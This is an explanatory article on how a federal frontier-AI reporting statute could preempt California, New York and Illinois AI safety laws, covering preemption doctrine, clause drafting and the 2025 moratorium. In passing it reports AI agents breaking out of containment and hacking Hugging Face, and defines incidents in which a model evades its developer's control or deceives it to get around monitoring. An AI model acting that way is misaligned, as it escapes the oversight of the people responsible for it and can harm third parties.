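# Federal preemption of state AI laws in a compute and frontier-AI reporting statute

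## How a federal reporting law can displace state law

Federal preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the U.S. Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land." The doctrine shapes the rules for drugs, banks, airlines, cars and most other large industries. It now matters for artificial intelligence because Congress is considering bills that would require frontier developers to report their training runs, safety practices and accidents to the federal government. Frontier developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models using more than a set amount of computation, usually 10^26 arithmetical operations. California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) already impose similar duties on them. Congress therefore has to decide whether those state laws end, survive or become part of the federal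 system, or else leave the question to the courts.

The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, summarizes the general debate. Supporters of preemption cite the benefits of uniform national rules and the expertise of federal agencies. Opponents value state experimentation, government closer to citizens, and state courts' role in compensating people whom regulators failed to protect. The uniformity argument is fairly weak for reporting duties, since a company can send the same facts to two offices, while a carmaker cannot sensibly build fifty versions of a car. Still, each state may define an incident differently and set its own deadline, and every extra copy of a sensitive report adds to the risk of theft.

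### What the federal government would collect

The federal government once designed a similar reporting system and then dropped it. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require reports from AI developers. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which surveys American industry for defense purposes, published a detailed proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024.

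Companies had to report a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or a computing cluster with links faster than 300 gigabits per second between its machines and a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10^26 operations. The rule thus covered companies that owned machines capable of training a model as well as companies that trained one. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that the total reporting burden was 5,000 hours a year.

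Each quarter a company would have emailed the bureau a notice of any such activity planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, with 30 days to answer them. They had to cover:

- training activities, and the physical and digital security around them
- who owned and held the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and how the company protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what the company did about them
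- other matters of safety, reliability or national security

For clusters, the 2023 order also required the location and the total computing power. A company that stopped such work still had to confirm each quarter, for seven quarters, that it had stopped. The answers were confidential under the Defense Production Act, the 1950 statute the bureau relied on for its power to demand information. That act forbids publication unless the President decides that secrecy would harm the national defense. The proposed text also gave the states no access to the answers.

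The department collected a first round of answers through a mandatory survey in January 2024, but the rule never became final. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists it as proposed. President Donald Trump rescinded the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* describes the voluntary scheme in Trump's 2026 order, due by 1 August 2026, for developers to engage with the government before they release a model. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* nevertheless rates the new order as broader and further-reaching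 than the old one. Because one president can undo another's order in a day, anyone who wants reporting to last has good reason to want a statute.

### Express, field and conflict preemption

Preemption is express when the words of a federal statute displace state law, and implied when judges infer the displacement from what Congress did. The two grounds for implied preemption are field and conflict.

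Field preemption applies where federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that no room remains for state rules. It displaces even state rules that agree with the federal ones. The closest precedent for a register of training runs is *Hines v. Davidowitz* (1941), in which the Supreme Court held that federal immigration law preempted a Pennsylvania statute requiring foreigners to register with the state, because Congress had already set up a complete registration system. The Court reasoned the same way about an Arizona law in 2012. A developer would have a weak argument that a national register of large training runs is just as exclusive, though the argument would be stronger if Congress justified the register by national defense, as the Commerce Department did in 2024. The registration cases relied on the federal government's special responsibility for foreigners,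 and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Court has refused to infer field preemption merely because a federal scheme is comprehensive.

Conflict preemption covers state laws that obstruct a federal purpose or that a company cannot obey while also obeying federal law. In the standard example of impossibility, federal law forbids the sale of avocados with more than 7% oil and a state forbids the sale of those with less than 8%, so nobody can lawfully sell avocados in that state. Reporting requirements seldom conflict this way, because a company can file both reports. They would conflict if federal law forbade a developer to disclose something that a state required it to publish, and they might conflict if the developer needed federal permission to change a document. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), generic drug makers defeated state claims over missing warnings because they could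 not change their labels on their own, even though they could have asked the federal regulator for help.

Obstruction is a looser ground for preemption. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court held that federal sanctions on Burma preempted a Massachusetts law restricting state purchases from companies that did business there. The two laws had the same aim, but the state law upset the degree of pressure that Congress had chosen. Justice Clarence Thomas has long rejected this branch of the doctrine because he thinks it leads judges to enforce purposes that Congress never enacted, and Justice Neil Gorsuch joined him in 2020.

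Recent rulings suggest that a statute's text now counts for more than its supposed purpose. In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (April 2026), six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court refused to find a suit against a military contractor preempted. They held that state law yields only to rights or restrictions that stem from the Constitution or from a valid federal statute or treaty. *Justice Thomas Assigns Himself A Majority Opinion* (2026), published the same day on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, described the vote as a bad sign for the chemical company Monsanto, which had its own preemption case coming up. Monsanto won that case, *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), in the Supreme Court by seven votes to two. Thomas, Sotomayor, Kagan and Barrett were in the majority both times, but Monsanto, unlike the contractor, had an express preemption clause to rely on.

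### Ceilings, floors, savings clauses, sunsets and silence

A ceiling clause bars states from requiring more than federal law does on the same subject. In a reporting law, it might read, "No State may impose on a frontier developer any requirement in addition to or different from the requirements of this Act." The phrase "in addition to or different from" appears in a number of federal statutes, and its effect is fairly well settled. It displaces an additional state rule even when a company could easily obey both, as the Supreme Court held in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), a case about California's rules for slaughterhouses. Under the two statutes where the Court has addressed the question, states could still keep a rule that matched the federal one and add their own remedy, such as damages.

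Small changes in the wording of a preemption clause can greatly change which state laws it displaces. A ban on state laws "related to" frontier models would reach any law that refers to them or has a connection with them, unless the effect is remote. A ban that applies only where federal rules are "covering" a subject is narrower. In *CSX Transportation v. Easterwood* (1993), a suit over a collision at a railroad crossing, federal speed limits displaced the claim that the train went too fast, but federal rules on crossings did not displace the claim about inadequate warning devices. A ban on state "requirements" normally includes the duties that judges enforce in negligence suits, whereas the Court read "a law or regulation" in a boat safety statute to mean only enacted rules. Using "requirements" in a reporting bill may therefore end such suits against AI developers.

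A floor clause sets a federal minimum, displacing weaker state rules and leaving stricter ones in force: "This Act supersedes a State reporting requirement only to the extent that the State requires less than this Act." Some consumer statutes achieve the same result by displacing only "inconsistent" state laws and providing that a law that protects consumers more is not inconsistent.

A savings clause lists what the federal statute does not preempt. One might read, "Nothing in this Act affects State law on electricity, water or land use, or liability at common law." The Supreme Court has twice read such clauses to protect city ordinances too, although the text mentioned only a "State".

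A sunset clause makes a provision expire on a set date unless Congress renews it: "Section 8 (preemption of State law) expires five years after enactment." A state law that Congress has displaced usually stays on the books, so it can operate again after the preemption provision expires, unless the state legislature has repealed it. If the federal reporting duties expire but the ban on state reporting duties does not, no government collects the reports.

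A reporting law that does not mention state law is the simplest to draft. It could read, "A frontier developer shall report to the Secretary each training run above 10^26 operations." The 2024 rule took this form, and the bureau certified only that it had no federalism implications. Field and conflict preemption can still displace state law under such a statute, and courts then decide which state laws survive one lawsuit at a time.

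### How courts read the clauses

Courts long resolved doubts about preemption in the states' favor. *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a medical-device case, restated the presumption against preemption, under which judges in every preemption case start by assuming that Congress did not displace the states' historic powers over health and safety unless that was its clear and manifest purpose. In *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), a dispute over Puerto Rico's power to restructure public debts, the Court suggested that the presumption does not apply when a statute contains an express preemption clause. Lower courts have disagreed ever since. In 2023, the Congressional Research Service counted four federal appeals courts that had dropped the presumption for express clauses and one, the Third Circuit, that had kept it for areas that states have historically regulated. The American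 Free Enterprise Chamber of Commerce (2026) complained of continuing confusion among the courts in a March 2026 brief supporting Monsanto.

The majority in *Durnell* did not settle whether the presumption against preemption applies to express preemption clauses. It decided an express-clause case from the text and never mentioned the presumption. A state defending its AI law against a federal ceiling should probably not count on the presumption, especially California, whose cases go to the Ninth Circuit, one of the four circuits that do not apply it to express clauses. Even under the Third Circuit's approach, it is arguable whether the presumption would apply, because reporting on frontier models could be seen as a new subject or as part of public safety, which states have always regulated.

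*Durnell* also shows that an agency can set the ceiling by deciding not to require something. John Durnell had used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years, developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma and won $1.25 million from a Missouri jury because the label carried no cancer warning. The federal pesticide statute bars state labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" its own. The Environmental Protection Agency had approved the label without a cancer warning, and its regulations required Monsanto to use the label as approved. The majority reasoned that the approved label was therefore itself the federal requirement, so a state duty to add a warning was an additional requirement. Durnell argued that Missouri and the federal statute both simply required adequate warnings, but the Court said this comparison was made at "far too high a level of generality".

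Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's dissent, which Gorsuch joined, makes a strong argument based on the statute's terms. Under the pesticide law, registration is no defense to a charge of misbranding, and the agency had once penalized Monsanto over a label it had approved. Jackson argued that the federal requirement was the general duty to warn adequately, and that Missouri law simply imposed the same duty. But the majority's reading is now the law. Hjelmaas, in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, expects companies to rely on it wherever a federal approval system has a similar clause.

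Whether an AI statute preempts state law therefore depends partly on whether the federal office approves a developer's safety framework or only receives it. Approval that binds the developer to the approved text could stop a state from requiring a section on a risk that the office chose to leave out. If the office only receives the framework, a court has no comparable decision on which to base preemption. Justice Thomas joined the majority but wrote separately to question whether agency action can preempt state law at all, and no other justice joined that opinion.

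Savings clauses protect less state law than their wording suggests. The savings clause in the federal car-safety statute provides that complying with a federal standard does not exempt anyone from common-law liability. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the plaintiff sued over a car without a driver's airbag. The Court held that, because of the savings clause, the statute's express preemption clause did not cover the suit. But it also held that the savings clause placed no "special burden" on conflict preemption, and that the suit was preempted because a state duty to install airbags would have obstructed a federal plan. Federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among airbags and other passive restraints so that airbags would be introduced gradually.

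*Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) shows the limit of this principle. A federal rule again gave carmakers a choice, this time between two kinds of rear seatbelt, and a state claim would again have removed it. The claim survived because the regulators had offered the choice for minor reasons of design and cost, and preserving it was not a significant objective of the rule. This matters to drafters because, if the findings of an AI reporting act or the agency's explanation of its rules describe a carefully balanced national burden on developers, a company can cite that balance against a state law that the savings clause seemed to protect.

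The Constitution also limits the form of the preemption clause. A federal statute barred states from authorizing sports betting. The Court struck down that provision in *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018) because it was a direct order to state legislatures and did not regulate private actors (Justia). Congress may not order a state legislature to pass a law or to refrain from passing one, just as it may not make states run a federal program.

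A preemption clause can be valid even if it is worded as an order to states. The Airline Deregulation Act provides that no state shall "enact or enforce" laws on airline prices, routes or services. The Court treats this provision as valid because it gives airlines a federal right to operate free of such laws. A preemption clause in an AI act is safest when the same act places duties on developers and frees them from other duties. A clause that only told states to stop legislating on AI, without setting a federal rule for companies or giving them a federal right, would invite a challenge under *Murphy*.

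### Four state duties under three statutes

Four state duties illustrate these differences. Duty A requires a developer to publish a safety framework, a document describing how the developer tests for and limits dangerous capabilities. Duty B requires the developer to report to a state office critical safety incidents, such as the theft of model weights or loss of control of a model. Duty C requires the developer to register large training runs and computing clusters with the state. Duty D requires a data center operator to report the center's electricity and water use.

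Suppose Congress enacts the 2024 reporting system as a statute that requires only confidential reports on training runs and clusters. The statute could include the model ceiling, the model floor or no preemption clause.

| State duty | Bare ceiling | Bare floor | Silent statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Publish a safety framework | Ends | Survives | Probably survives |
| B. Report incidents to a state office | Ends | Survives | Probably survives |
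| C. Register training runs and clusters | Ends where it goes beyond the federal duty; an exact copy may survive | Survives if at least as strict | Open to challenge |
| D. Report electricity and water use | Ends for a developer's own data centers, read literally | Survives | Survives |

Duty C is the hardest to classify because it overlaps with the federal duty. Under the ceiling, a state could argue that its register adds nothing because it covers the same facts at the same threshold. A developer would answer that a second filing to a second office is itself an addition. The cases on parallel duties do not settle the point, since they mostly concern what a company must do and what a plaintiff can recover if it does not. Under the silent statute, the state's risk comes from making its register public. Congress would have promised confidentiality for the same facts, and a court could see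 a public register as an obstacle to that promise. An equivalence clause, under which a federal filing counts as a state filing, would remove the duplication without displacing any state duty, but it would not by itself give the state a copy of the filing.

The ceiling's wording creates a problem for duty D. It protects frontier developers from "any requirement", which includes a water report. Two identical data centers on the same road could then face different rules because a frontier developer runs one and a cloud company runs the other. A court might well resist that result, and it could draw on a nuclear power case. Federal law occupies the field of nuclear safety, yet in 1983 the Supreme Court let California block new reactors on economic grounds. Congress could avoid litigation over this question by adding a sentence that limits the ceiling to reports on training runs and clusters.

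The most serious losses are A and B. The federal statute in this example requires neither a public framework nor incident reports, so the ceiling ends both state duties without replacing them. The drafting question for any such bill is whether it regulates the same subjects it takes from the states. The Constitution does not require a match, and Congress has sometimes deliberately avoided one. For example, it barred state rules on airline prices because it wanted the market, rather than any government, to set them. A sponsor who wants the same for AI safety frameworks can write that into the bill, but it should not happen by accident because the preemption section uses a broader term than the reporting section.

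## The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws that require AI developers to publish a safety framework (duty A) and report incidents to a state office (duty B). None of the three laws requires a register of training runs and computing clusters (duty C), and separate laws on data centers cover electricity and water use (duty D). A federal ceiling would therefore mostly affect duties A and B, which the three states have written in almost the same words.

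As of December 2026, California's frontier AI law is the only one of the three in force. Governor Gavin Newsom approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced the original text with one closer to California's, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains the change for developers. The amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, takes effect the same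 day.

### Who the laws cover and what they require

The thresholds are the same in all three states. Each law sets the threshold for a frontier developer at 10^26 operations, counts later fine-tuning and other material changes toward that total, and covers a company as soon as it starts such a training run. A frontier developer is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers.

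A smaller frontier developer must still publish a short transparency report with each new model, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the main penalty section in each law applies only to large developers, so a small one that hides an incident breaks the law without risking a fine under that section.

Catastrophic risk is the central term in these laws. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

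- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

A large developer's framework has to describe how the company decides that a model could pose such a risk and how it responds. It must also cover other topics, including the security of unreleased model weights, the use of outside assessors and the risks of using models inside the company. The laws do not set the danger thresholds or the safeguards. A California State Assembly committee analysis said that SB 53 requires developers "to explain whether and how they assess, mitigate, and manage catastrophic risks". A company that fails to follow its own framework violates the law, which gives a cautious company a reason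 to promise little. New York requires a description "in detail", which may weaken that incentive somewhat.

John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) defends mandated transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. This is a reasonable argument for letting companies write the first version of the rules, but only if someone outside the company checks what they wrote.

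Developers must publish the transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. A small developer's report gives basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material from published documents, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years.

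Large developers also send the state confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The summaries cover models that the public cannot yet use and that no transparency report describes. They are normally due every three months. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the state, but New York and Illinois must agree to the change.

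Only Illinois requires an audit. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor each year, give the auditor access to unredacted material and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's section on frameworks and transparency, which includes following its own framework. The act does not require the auditor to judge whether that framework is strict enough.

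New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a disclosure statement with the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people, and to pay a share of the program's running costs. The statements contain nothing about training runs or clusters. Each state can use them to publish a list of the large developers that have filed, while California has no equivalent way to compile one.

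| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Published framework | Large developers | Large developers, "in detail" | Large developers |
| Transparency report | All; more from large developers | Same | Same, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
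| Deadline for imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Internal-use summaries | Quarterly, or the developer's own schedule | Quarterly, or an agreed schedule | Quarterly, or an agreed schedule |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly |
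| Disclosure statement and fee | No | Every two years | Yearly |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum main penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who sues for it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

### Stolen weights on a Monday

The California, New York and Illinois laws each treat the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A large frontier developer that offers its model in all three states would therefore have no incident report to file in any of them if intruders copied the weights but the theft hurt nobody.

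The theft could still lead to other filings. If the developer materially changes its framework in response, it must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. If the intruders succeeded because the developer had ignored its own framework, it has violated the California and New York laws even though it has no incident to report. Illinois's framework duty starts a year later.

Now suppose the developer also learns that morning that the thieves used the model to shut down a hospital's computers, and that a patient suffered an injury as a result. It must then file:

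- **California:** a report to the Office of Emergency Services by Tuesday, 26 January
- **New York:** a report to the new office in the Department of Financial Services by 9 a.m. on Thursday, 14 January
- **Illinois:** a report to the emergency management agency and to the attorney general, also by 9 a.m. on Thursday, 14 January

The reports are nearly identical in content. Each state requires the date, why the event qualifies and a short plain statement of what happened, and the reporting systems also cover whether the incident involved internal use. The same one-page report could probably go to all four recipients. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, by 9 a.m. on Tuesday. The wording leaves some doubt about whether this warning replaces the ordinary report, so a careful company would send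 both.

The 24-hour rule applies when a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk, but the theft of model weights is not a critical safety incident until someone has been hurt. Read literally, the laws require no warning about stolen weights that are about to cause a first injury. The only category that clearly applies before any harm covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

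The California legislature wrote a wider definition of a critical safety incident for SB 53's whistleblower section, which includes a theft of model weights that leads to damage to or loss of property. That definition helps determine which employees the section protects, but it does not widen what the company must report.

### SB 53 in its first year

The harm condition has already kept one serious incident outside SB 53. OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but California said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). That follows fairly directly from the text, since a loss of control normally counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said Governor Newsom should have accepted the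 original proposal, SB 1047, which he vetoed in 2024.

The gap undermines the law's main purpose. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks so that lawmakers can act on more than guesses. It also concludes that California must make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. Such a system needs early evidence, including cases where an agent breaks into another company's systems without injuring anyone.

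OpenAI itself wanted a stronger law. In August 2026 it asked for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards", according to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, and LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) noted that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed. The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November with the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They call for:

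- baseline standards that the state sets for all AI companies
- independent testing during training, development and deployment
- wider incident reporting
- state power to order an emergency shutdown
- state power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input

These are proposals, and the legislature would have to enact the new powers. Newsom has already signed two related bills. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors.

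The public cannot yet tell how many reports developers have filed. SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from the state's public records law, and the state will not start publishing its annual anonymized incident information until 2027. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have been penalized under SB 53, and no court appears to have ruled on any of the three laws.

### Do three laws make a costly patchwork?

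In July 2026, the law firm Skadden told its clients that Illinois had added to a growing patchwork of state AI laws, which also cover subjects such as chatbots and hiring (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Other firms saw more uniformity in the frontier laws alone. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) found one core template in all three states, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concluded that the three states had created "essentially a national framework".

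The table mostly supports the second reading. A company can publish one framework on its website for all three states if it is detailed enough for New York, and one transparency report if its risk summaries are machine-readable. The incident deadlines differ, but a company that reports to every state within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. Where the laws differ only in strictness, a developer can satisfy all three by following the strictest, which gives it a single standard, though a more demanding one than California's law alone.

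Beyond the requirements the three laws share, the main additions are the Illinois audit and the disclosure programs in New York and Illinois, both of which charge fees. Each of these two states requires its own registration, and the renewal dates differ. Three attorneys general and three court systems will interpret the laws, so even identical wording could come to mean different things over time. New York's office can also add reporting and publication requirements by regulation.

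The best available evidence on cost is Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), which compared the three laws for developers. The firm expected companies already prepared for California and New York to need "only modest adjustments" for Illinois and no significant new spending for more than a year. It identified the audit as the main new burden and warned that few firms have both audit experience and expertise in AI safety. This is a legal adviser's judgment, without a dollar figure or data from companies, but it is somewhat credible because a firm that sells compliance advice has little reason to understate the work.

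The Commerce Department estimated that its abandoned 2024 rule would take all companies together 5,000 hours a year, or about two and a half full-time jobs, although that rule required different information. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of a company that qualifies as a large developer. These figures give only a rough sense of scale and don't measure the cost of the state laws, but together with Latham's assessment they make it hard to argue that the current duties are a serious expense for companies of this size.

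The patchwork argument is stronger when applied to future laws. If California enacts the November recommendations but New York and Illinois do not, developers will face one state that can halt a model or limit how it improves itself and two that mainly require disclosure. A company cannot easily train a model under one state's limits and ignore them elsewhere. Congress could preempt state limits on development and leave the reporting duties in place, since the argument for uniformity does not require treating the two alike.

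### How the state laws anticipate federal law

All three states expected that Congress might act, so each law contains an equivalence clause. At the signing of the Illinois law, Pritzker said that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation", Capitol News Illinois reported.

SB 53's clause covers incident reporting. It lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document by state regulation. The federal document must set incident-reporting standards "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and it must aim to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It does not have to require any report to California. Once a developer declares to the office that it intends to follow the federal standard, the state treats it as complying with the incident-reporting section to the extent that it meets that standard.

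If the developer falls short of that standard, it violates California law. Because a guidance document can qualify, a voluntary federal standard could become binding under California law on a developer that chose it. The clause does not cover the framework, the transparency report or the duty to submit internal-use summaries.

If the federal rule no longer meets SB 53's conditions, the office "shall revoke" the designation. The developer then loses its deemed compliance, and California's 15-day duty applies to it again without a new vote in the legislature. The law provides no grace period, so a developer that relied on the federal route would be wise to keep its California procedures ready.

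New York's clause is almost the same, and its office must also revoke a designation that no longer qualifies. The one important addition is that a developer using the federal route must send the state a copy of each incident report at the same time as it sends the report to federal authorities. New York therefore avoids duplicate standards and still sees the reports, whereas California could designate a federal rule and see none of them.

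Illinois's version is broader because it offers deemed compliance with the whole act, including the audit duty, but it is harder to use. The federal rule must match the act's incident reporting, address catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way and require independent audits at least as strict. The act says the agency "shall" designate such rules, while California and New York say "may", and it does not require copies for the state.

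The Illinois act does not specify whether a developer's deemed compliance ends when a federal rule stops qualifying, a gap the legislature could close with one sentence. The agency must issue updated guidance on its website, but only the developer's own revocation expressly ends deemed compliance. The state could argue that a rule it has removed from the list is no longer a "designated" rule, a reading that makes sense of the clause as a whole. A developer could answer that California and New York wrote an automatic end into their laws and Illinois did not.

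The states may also disagree on whether a federal reporting deadline is acceptable. The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 would give developers 15 days to report, a deadline that Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) traces to California's model. A federal rule with that deadline could qualify in California, but New York and Illinois could reasonably conclude that it is not substantially equivalent to their 72-hour deadlines. Congress has not yet enacted an incident-reporting duty that any of the three offices could designate.

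SB 53 also does not apply where federal law preempts it, which the Supremacy Clause would ensure anyway, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer. The contract exception matters more, because a federal agency could use it without any action by Congress. California's technology department must also review the law's main definitions each year and recommend aligning them with federal ones where that fits the law's purposes.

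A separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would stop applying altogether once the federal government imposed overlapping requirements on frontier developers. Its summary includes no test of whether those requirements are as strict as the state's, so a weak federal law could end a stronger state one. The equivalence clauses that the three states enacted avoid that result, but only while Congress leaves the underlying state duties in force. If a federal ceiling ended those duties and the federal standard later weakened, California would have no 15-day rule to return to.

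## The 2025 moratorium and executive order

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to suspend state AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision, and President Trump later tried to limit state laws by executive order. Neither measure created a federal reporting duty to replace the state ones, so a developer released from reporting to a state would not have had to report to anyone.

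### The ten-year moratorium

The moratorium was a clause in the 2025 budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The House text, reproduced in the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), provided that for ten years after enactment "no State or political subdivision thereof may enforce" any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems, or automated decision systems that had entered interstate commerce. The same section gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize federal computer systems but imposed no requirements on AI developers.

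States could still have passed AI laws, but the Senate Commerce Committee's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* predicted that few would do so if they could not enforce them. If the clause had become law with the rest of the bill on 4 July 2025, California could have enacted SB 53 that September but could not have enforced it until July 2035.

The clause had two exceptions. The first was for laws that help AI along, and a law had to pass three tests to qualify:

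- Its primary purpose and effect had to be to remove legal obstacles to AI or to streamline procedures such as permits.
- It could not impose a substantive requirement on AI, including documentation, unless federal law imposed that requirement or a general law applied it equally to comparable systems.
- Any fee had to be reasonable and based on cost.

Because these tests are joined by "and", a law has to pass all of them, which makes the exception much narrower than it looks. An ordinary consumer protection statute treats AI like any other product, but its purpose is not to promote AI, so it fails the first test if that test is read literally. A state would have had to argue that such a statute does not regulate AI at all.

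The second exception preserved any provision to the extent that violating it carried a criminal penalty. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the House added this exception and the words about interstate commerce shortly before passing the bill 215 to 214.

Duty A, the published safety framework, would have become unenforceable for models on the market. The clause lists documentation among the requirements it blocks, so it would have covered the framework even if the duty is read as regulating the developer rather than its model. Duty B, incident reporting, would also have become unenforceable for an accident involving a released model.

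It is less clear whether the moratorium would have barred Duty C. A model in training is not yet on sale, so a state could have argued that it had not "entered into interstate commerce" and that the state could require the developer to register the training run. A developer would have answered that it was building the model for a national market with chips from other states. The state's reading fits the words better. It would also have preserved parts of Duties A and B, such as reports that an unreleased model's weights had been stolen. But states might then have been able to ask about a model only before its release, which is hard to defend as policy.

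A state could also have preserved all three duties by making violations a crime. SB 53 relies on civil fines, so California would have had to threaten developers with prosecution to keep receiving their reports.

### Broadband money and the Senate vote

The Senate considered the budget bill under reconciliation, which lets a simple majority pass a bill but restricts provisions unrelated to the budget. Senate Republicans rewrote the moratorium as a condition on money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which Congress created in 2021 to extend high-speed internet. According to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, the June text tied the ten-year pause to $500 million in new BEAD funds. Bullock (2025) explains in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that the final drafts put BEAD money at risk only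 in states that accepted a share of the new funds. A state could thus have kept its AI laws by turning down the new funds, so this version was closer to paying states to hold back on AI regulation than to preempting their laws.

Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main sponsor in the Senate, agreed with fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn to shorten the pause to five years, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). Blackburn abandoned the deal within a day. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the provision. The margin somewhat exaggerates the opposition, because even Cruz voted to strike it, as the IAPP reported. The provision had the support of White House advisers and of companies including Microsoft and Meta. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) described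 it as a top priority for those companies.

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, introduced a five-year version of the moratorium in September 2025 as H.R. 5388, the American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act. It would halve the time before states could resume enforcement, but it again set no reporting standard for that period. Congress has not enacted it. Late in 2025 the White House and the technology industry pressed Congress to put preemption into the annual defense bill, which nearly always passes, but Congress left it out. Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025) called this the administration's second major defeat of the year on AI.

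### The executive order and its results

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 11 December 2025. The order calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and directs officials to act against state laws until one exists. A draft leaked in November had criticized SB 53 by name, but the signed order names only a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination (unlawful unequal treatment that results from the use of an AI system).

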